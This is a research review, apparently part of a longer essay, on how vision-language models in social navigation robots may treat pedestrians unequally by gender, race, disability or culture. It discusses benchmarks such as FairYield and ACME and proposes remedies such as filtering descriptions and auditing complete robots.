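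Bias can also enter through the words a model uses for a person. In *Language as Cost*, GPT-4o describes the scene and a smaller model scores the dangers, so anything in the description can affect the score. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL to describe 3,346 traffic scenes and told it not to call pedestrians anything else, but still had to remove 203 mentions of male pedestrians and 55 of female ones. The tone of a description can vary too. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) had GPT-4o describe its work as a caregiving robot for 138 kinds of people. Texts about disabled people averaged 0.125 on a measure of how positive the language was, compared with 0.153 for texts about race, ethnicity or nationality. The difference is small, and Korpan didn't test whether it would change what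 a robot does.

Unequal treatment could arise most directly from the score that G2-Nav's VLM gives each person, which multiplies the hill of cost around them. With the hill dimensions used earlier, passing one metre in front of a walker adds a cost of 0.84 per point of the score. If waiting has a cost of 2, the robot cuts in front of somebody with a score of 2, at a cost of 1.68, but waits for somebody with a score of 3, because cutting in would have a cost of 2.52. The robot could therefore treat two people who walk in exactly the same way differently because their scores differ by one point. A higher score can benefit a person by making the robot wait, but it also makes the robot keep its distance, as if the person were dangerous.

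The prompt is the remaining way for customs and prejudices to enter the system. A designer may write in a local custom, such as passing on the right. Users can add their own prejudices, since a system like BehAV could apply a written rule about people in certain clothes as easily as one about grass.

### One scene, many pedestrians

Yoldas and colleagues built the FairYield benchmark to test whether a model's decision to stop for a pedestrian depends on who the pedestrian is. The benchmark concerns cars, but VLM-Social-Nav asks GPT-4V a similar question, and the model can also answer "stop". The team had reason to expect bias because studies in the United States had found that human drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited about 32 percent longer to cross.

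The text test starts from photographs taken from cars. The researchers picked scenes in which a single pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. Qwen3-VL described each scene. The researchers then deleted every mention of gender and dropped the descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They made many versions of each description, adding only the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, or a combination such as gender and age. They asked each model whether the car should stop. Since nothing else in the text changes, a difference in the stop rate must come from the added words.

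| Model | Median stop rate (%) | Examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | about 70 | Women 61, gender not stated 92, paralysed people 10 |
| Mistral | almost 100 | Women 98, men 97 |
| Llama-3.1 | almost 100 | Paralysed people 95, all other disability labels at least 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | almost 100 | Gaps of about 0.5 points between some religions |

Qwen-3 showed large differences between groups. It stopped in about 980 fewer scenes out of 3,157 when the pedestrian was described as a woman than when gender was unstated. It stopped for men more often than for women, but less often than for people of unstated gender. It also stopped less often for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD than for people described as able-bodied, and its rates were especially low for some combinations of gender with age, ethnicity or disability.

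GPT-4o's differences were small, and most were not statistically significant. It stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones, but a gap of 0.5 points is about 16 scenes. With so many scenes, a test can detect differences that would rarely affect anyone. Newer models aren't necessarily fairer, since Qwen-3 was the newest of the four. It was also a small version, with 8 billion parameters, that could run on board a robot. FairYield includes none of the strongest models of 2026.

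All four models stopped least often, or nearly so, for people described as paralysed, possibly because the label contradicts a scene in which the person is about to cross on foot. But a confusing description is a poor reason to drive on, and this contradiction can't explain the result for women.

The team recorded whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability, which may also enlarge the gaps. If adding "woman" lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48, a planner that acts on the one-word answer, as VLM-Social-Nav's does, would drive on instead of stopping. If the planner used the probability itself as a cost, that cost would change by only 0.04.

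### Why the photographs prove less

Replacing the pedestrian in a photograph is harder than changing a word, so FairYield's image test uses the model's own answers to select and group the photographs. For each of 23,812 photographs with one pedestrian, the team asked the VLM whether the person intended to cross, and whether stopping was both necessary and enough for a safe crossing. They kept the photographs for which the model answered yes to both. They then asked, in separate questions, whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's gender, skin tone, ethnicity and other attributes were, and compared stop rates across the groups the model had assigned.

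| Model | Median stop rate (%) | Examples, by the model's own guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | Women 35, men 28 |
| SPHINX | 15 | Black people 20, white people 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | Fair skin 7, brown skin 6, dark skin 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1 | Indian people 50, most others below 4 |

Yoldas and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-VL's result to the bias of human drivers, which it does resemble. SPHINX showed the opposite bias, stopping twice as often for people it judged Black as for people it judged white. Qwen3-VL favoured women, whereas the text model Qwen-3 stopped for them least. Stopping therefore varied with each model's guesses about people, but not in a consistent direction.

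They also don't show that the guesses caused the differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stops for 10 percent of pedestrians by day and for none at night, whatever their skin tone. Out of 100 pedestrians by day, it labels 80 as fair-skinned and 20 as dark-skinned. Out of 100 at night, it labels 20 as fair-skinned and 80 as dark-skinned because the light is poor. In total, the model stops for 8 of the 100 people it calls fair-skinned and 2 of the 100 it calls dark-skinned, although skin tone played no part in the decision. The filter questions are meant to keep only comparable scenes, but the light, distance and road can still differ. Yoldas and colleagues accept that this makes the image test less robust than the text test.

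The low stop rates are a failure in their own right, because a model that stopped for only 1 percent of every group would treat the groups equally and still be useless for deciding when to give way. The test kept only photographs for which the model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. When the same model then answers that the car should not stop, at least one of its answers is wrong. For a typical group, this happened in about 70 percent of cases with Qwen3-VL, the best of the four models, and in about 99 percent with LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" 93 percent of the time even for fair-skinned pedestrians, the group for which its stop rate was highest.

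Generated images could provide a better test. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to make four versions of each of 50 everyday scenes, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They checked by hand that the backgrounds were almost identical. They then asked four VLMs from 2023 questions about jobs, such as whether a person in hospital clothing was a doctor or a nurse. All four tended to choose the job mostly held by people of the pictured person's gender. Answers about social status also differed by race. The study didn't ask about driving, but the same method would let a team show a robot's VLM one kerb with different people standing at it. The method would also work for GPT-4o, which FairYield's image test had to leave out because it refused to guess people's traits. With generated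 images, the researchers would already know those traits.

### Distance, security and rescue

A robot near people has to decide whether to stop and how far away to stay. Azeem and colleagues tested the choice of distance with two older LLMs, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model an unfinished sentence about a robot that could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away. The sentence named one trait of the person, such as nationality, religion, age or disability, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each ending.

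When the sentence was about the distance the person would prefer, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for an autistic person, and Mistral chose it for atheists and Jewish people. Some autistic people may well want more space, but the model had no information about what this person wanted. A robot that used these answers to set the width of its cost hills would visibly avoid some people and not others. Azeem and colleagues point out that keeping one's distance is a common way to slight someone.

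Acting as a security patrol, GPT-3.5 almost never rated anybody high risk except Iraqis, for whom the probability was about 0.5. Mistral's probability of a "high risk" rating averaged about 0.4. It was at least 0.5 for Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others, and was among the lowest for Japanese, British and European people. If a planner turned such ratings into danger scores, the robot would take longer routes around people because of their religion.

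In the rescue task, the models had to assign each person a priority. GPT-3.5 gave low priority to white people, able-bodied people, and cisgender men and women, and higher priority to most others. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly reasonable because disabled people and some minorities face greater danger in disasters. They add that rating someone "low" when "medium" was available could still show a lack of care. Because the difference in priority may be justified here, it is hard to define bias as any difference between groups.

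These sentences gave the models almost no information except the trait. A robot's prompt would also include the person's position and movement, which might reduce the effect. FairYield's text test is more realistic in this respect because it includes each trait in a full description of the street. The models Azeem and colleagues tested are also old, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

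### Choosing between two offices

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tested bias in a task that resembles choosing among candidate paths. A robot had to deliver a document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two equally distant human-resources offices. The VLM received two floor plans, each showing the route to one office in red, and profiles of the two recipients, Tom (25, Asian) and Mary (55, American). The researchers instructed the model to choose at random if both were equally suitable.

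Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently picked Mary, whatever kind of leave the document concerned. Liu and colleagues treat each delivery as work, so Mary would get an unfair share. They suggest that the models associated her age, gender and background with experience.

The test can't separate these explanations because the profiles differ in name, age and origin at once. Mary was also always the second option, and some models favour an option because of its position in the list. Azeem and colleagues avoided this problem in their own two-person tasks by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. The choice here was also about who should receive the document, not which way to drive, so the result is weak evidence about route costs. It does show that irrelevant personal details can decide where a robot goes.

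As a remedy, Liu and colleagues randomise the details before the model receives them. For each recipient, the software keeps the true name with probability *p* and otherwise swaps it for the other name, and it does the same for age and race. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can infer about a person from released data. For a detail with two possible values, the strength of the protection is

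$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A smaller ε means more protection, and ε is zero for a coin flip, where *p* is 0.5. The paper's definition of privacy requires the logarithm, but its description of the experiment omits it. Without the logarithm, ε for a coin flip would be 1.

Suppose that two profiles differ only in name, and that the model always picks "Mary" over "Tom" but chooses at random if both profiles show the same name. With *p* at 0.7, both profiles show the true name 49 percent of the time, and the real Mary gets the document. Both names are swapped 9 percent of the time, and Tom gets it. In the remaining 42 percent, the names match and each person has an even chance. The real Mary therefore gets 49 + 21 = 70 percent of the documents, whereas she would get all of them without the noise. With *p* at 0.5, she gets half.

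The experiment followed this pattern, and the choices became more even as the noise increased. This also makes it less likely that the models were just picking the second option, because changing the names and ages would not have stopped them from doing so. Liu and colleagues prove that the unfairness has an upper limit, which falls as ε falls.

The proof is useful when a system needs some of the information and an engineer has to decide how much to release. In the document test, the system needed none of it. Deleting the names, ages and races would have removed any basis for preferring Mary without giving the model false information. Noise is also a poor choice when a trait matters for safety. A filter with *p* at 0.7 would label three in ten blind pedestrians as sighted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strong privacy can make decisions worse when a task depends on such information.

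### Which side to pass on

A robot that treats everyone the same way can still be rude to most of them, because customs differ between cultures. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) reports that people tend to prefer robots that follow the norms of their own culture, including its norms for personal distance. The best measurements of how people move come from *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded pedestrians and human-operated robots at eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Germany and Spain. Overhead cameras at every site except the Spanish one produced 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracks.

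To measure passing sides, the team found every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other and recorded their positions when they were closest. In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Singapore and Japan, people tended to pass on the left, as they drive, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. In the crowded Asian sites, people often followed one another in lanes, so more of their close encounters were with someone in front or behind.

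A planner should therefore adjust the strength of the rule as well as its direction. Suppose a fraction *p* of people keep to the customary side, and meeting somebody who chooses a different side from the robot is as bad as driving 10 extra cells. The probability of such a meeting is 1 − *p* if the robot chooses the customary side and *p* if it chooses the other. Choosing the customary side therefore saves the equivalent of 10(2*p* − 1) cells on average. If 95 percent of people follow the custom, it's worth a detour of up to 9 cells. If 55 percent do, it's worth only 1, and the robot should usually go wherever there is more room.

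Personal distance varied less clearly. In open areas, the space people kept in front of them was similar everywhere, slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, people tolerated less room at their sides. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing the sideways differences to culture, because the corridors had different widths. Other comparisons in the data need the same caution, because Germany and Singapore are each represented by one university, and one of the two Japanese sites is a science museum, where people walk slowly and stop to look at things. Marpally and colleagues also cite a large survey that found differences in preferred distance by country, age and gender, but people may accept a different distance in a corridor from the one they say they prefer.

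There is even less evidence on how queueing differs between cultures. ACME's annotators tagged 328 drives in which a robot crossed a line of waiting people, but the paper doesn't compare how people queue in different countries. If a robot learns in one place that it may pass through a gap in a queue, that doesn't show that doing so is acceptable elsewhere.

### Test data from one city

Much of the evidence on social navigation comes from SCAND. *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) states that all its recordings come from Austin, Texas, and warns that they may contain regional habits such as keeping right and overtaking people on the left. SCAND supplied the 83 drives used to test G2-Nav, the training images for Fang and colleagues' path selector, and all 60 scenes in Munje and colleagues' benchmark, SocialNav-SUB. A high score on SocialNav-SUB therefore shows that a model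 agrees with people about scenes from one city.

Measuring a robot's distance from the human driver's path can penalise correct behaviour. If the driver in a recording passed a pedestrian 0.8 metres to the right, a robot that passes 0.8 metres to the left is 1.6 metres from the driver's path at that point. By comparison, G2-Nav's average distance from the drivers' paths was 0.55 metres. A system designed for Singapore could therefore look worse on SCAND because it had learned Singapore's custom.

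ACME's tests of navigation models don't show how much differences in customs matter. ViNT's predicted paths ended an average of 0.85 metres from the human operator's position on ACME, compared with 0.46 on SCAND, but SCAND was part of ViNT's training data. On MuSoHu, another collection, the error was 0.83 metres, almost the same as on ACME. Unfamiliar recordings therefore seem to explain the larger error on ACME at least as well as unfamiliar customs do.

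No published study appears to have tested a VLM navigation system across cultures. In the closest study, *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), people from different cultural backgrounds judged robot touches that an LLM had designed to express emotions. They recognised the emotion less well, and more often found the touch inappropriate, when it was designed for a culture other than their own. This suggests that an LLM can adapt to a culture if a prompt names it, but being touched by a robot is very different from meeting one in a corridor.

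Song and colleagues suggest adapting VLM-Social-Nav to countries where people walk on the left by changing "right" to "left" in the prompt. This is probably enough to correct the side on which the robot passes people, although they report no trial of the changed prompt. Editing the prompt helps less with a custom that people follow less strictly in narrow corridors, or one that nobody has thought to write down. Cai and colleagues argue that developers should test comfort and perceived safety in each culture, since findings from one region may not hold in another.

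The robot should also choose its rule based on the place rather than the person. Azeem and colleagues note that robotics researchers often equate culture with nationality, which ignores differences within a country. A robot that guessed nationality from appearance might label a Black British person as Jamaican or Nigerian and apply the wrong custom. A robot in London can instead use its location, and it can also observe which side people use there, as G2-Nav may do when it follows somebody who is going its way.

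### What to leave out of a description

The most obvious remedy for unfair scores is to remove personal details before the model scores anyone. FairYield gives some support for this. On average, the models stopped more often when the text omitted the pedestrian's traits, or when the VLM classed a trait as unclear. The exception was Mistral, which stopped less often when the text omitted gender. Yoldas and colleagues recommend filtering but did not test it as a remedy.

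When one model writes a description and another scores it, software can easily filter the text between them, for example by replacing "an elderly woman" with "the pedestrian". When a single VLM scores the image directly, the software would have to alter the image. Three ACME teams did this to protect privacy, masking people's whole bodies and supplying boxes and body positions instead. A robot could send its VLM the same kind of image, but Marpally and colleagues warn that ordinary vision models have difficulty handling masked people. Neither kind of filtering helps people whom the detector has missed.

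The mask would also hide a white cane. A blind pedestrian may not notice a silent robot or see that it has stopped to let them pass, so the robot should leave more room and perhaps make a sound. A sound wouldn't help a deaf pedestrian, and a wheelchair user can't step off a kerb to make way. Azeem and colleagues make the general point that personal traits matter in many robot tasks, but in different ways, so giving everybody the same output isn't always fair.

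Filtering by relevance therefore seems better. "An elderly Black woman with a white cane is stepping off the kerb" could become "A person with a white cane is stepping off the kerb". The cane helps the robot predict how the person will respond to it, and the other details don't. Age is harder to leave out because a child is more likely to run, but the robot can measure speed directly and could keep a wide margin around anyone small.

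Keeping the cane in the description brings back part of the original problem. Qwen-3's stop rates differed between almost every pair of disability labels, and a model that stops for 10 percent of people described as paralysed can't be trusted to work out what a disability requires. For the few traits that matter, an engineer could write the response by hand, so that the robot always waits and keeps a set distance when it detects a cane. The VLM would help recognise the cane but would not determine the robot's response to it. This is less flexible than asking the model for a judgment, but much easier to check.

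### An audit of the whole robot

No published audit appears to test whether a complete robot's cost map and routes treat people unequally. FairYield uses text and still images, Azeem and colleagues have models complete sentences, and Liu and colleagues have a model pick a recipient. None of these tests includes a planner that weighs a person's score against distance and obstacles. A planner could hide a difference in scores, for example if scores of 3 and 5 both make the robot wait, or it could turn a one-point difference into a different route.

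The existing robot trials are too small to show whether robots treat groups of people differently. If a robot gave way to 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, a team would need about 200 encounters with each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. VLM-Social-Nav's main trials had 84 runs with its own method and only seven participants in each scenario.

Replaying recorded decisions would be cheaper. A team could save the images, prompts and maps from ordinary drives, change only the pedestrian, and run the VLM and the planner again. Comparing the scores and routes would show whether the model treats people differently and whether the robot's path changes enough for pedestrians to notice. A replay can't show how a pedestrian would have reacted to the changed route, so the team would still need to measure distances and waiting times in the street.
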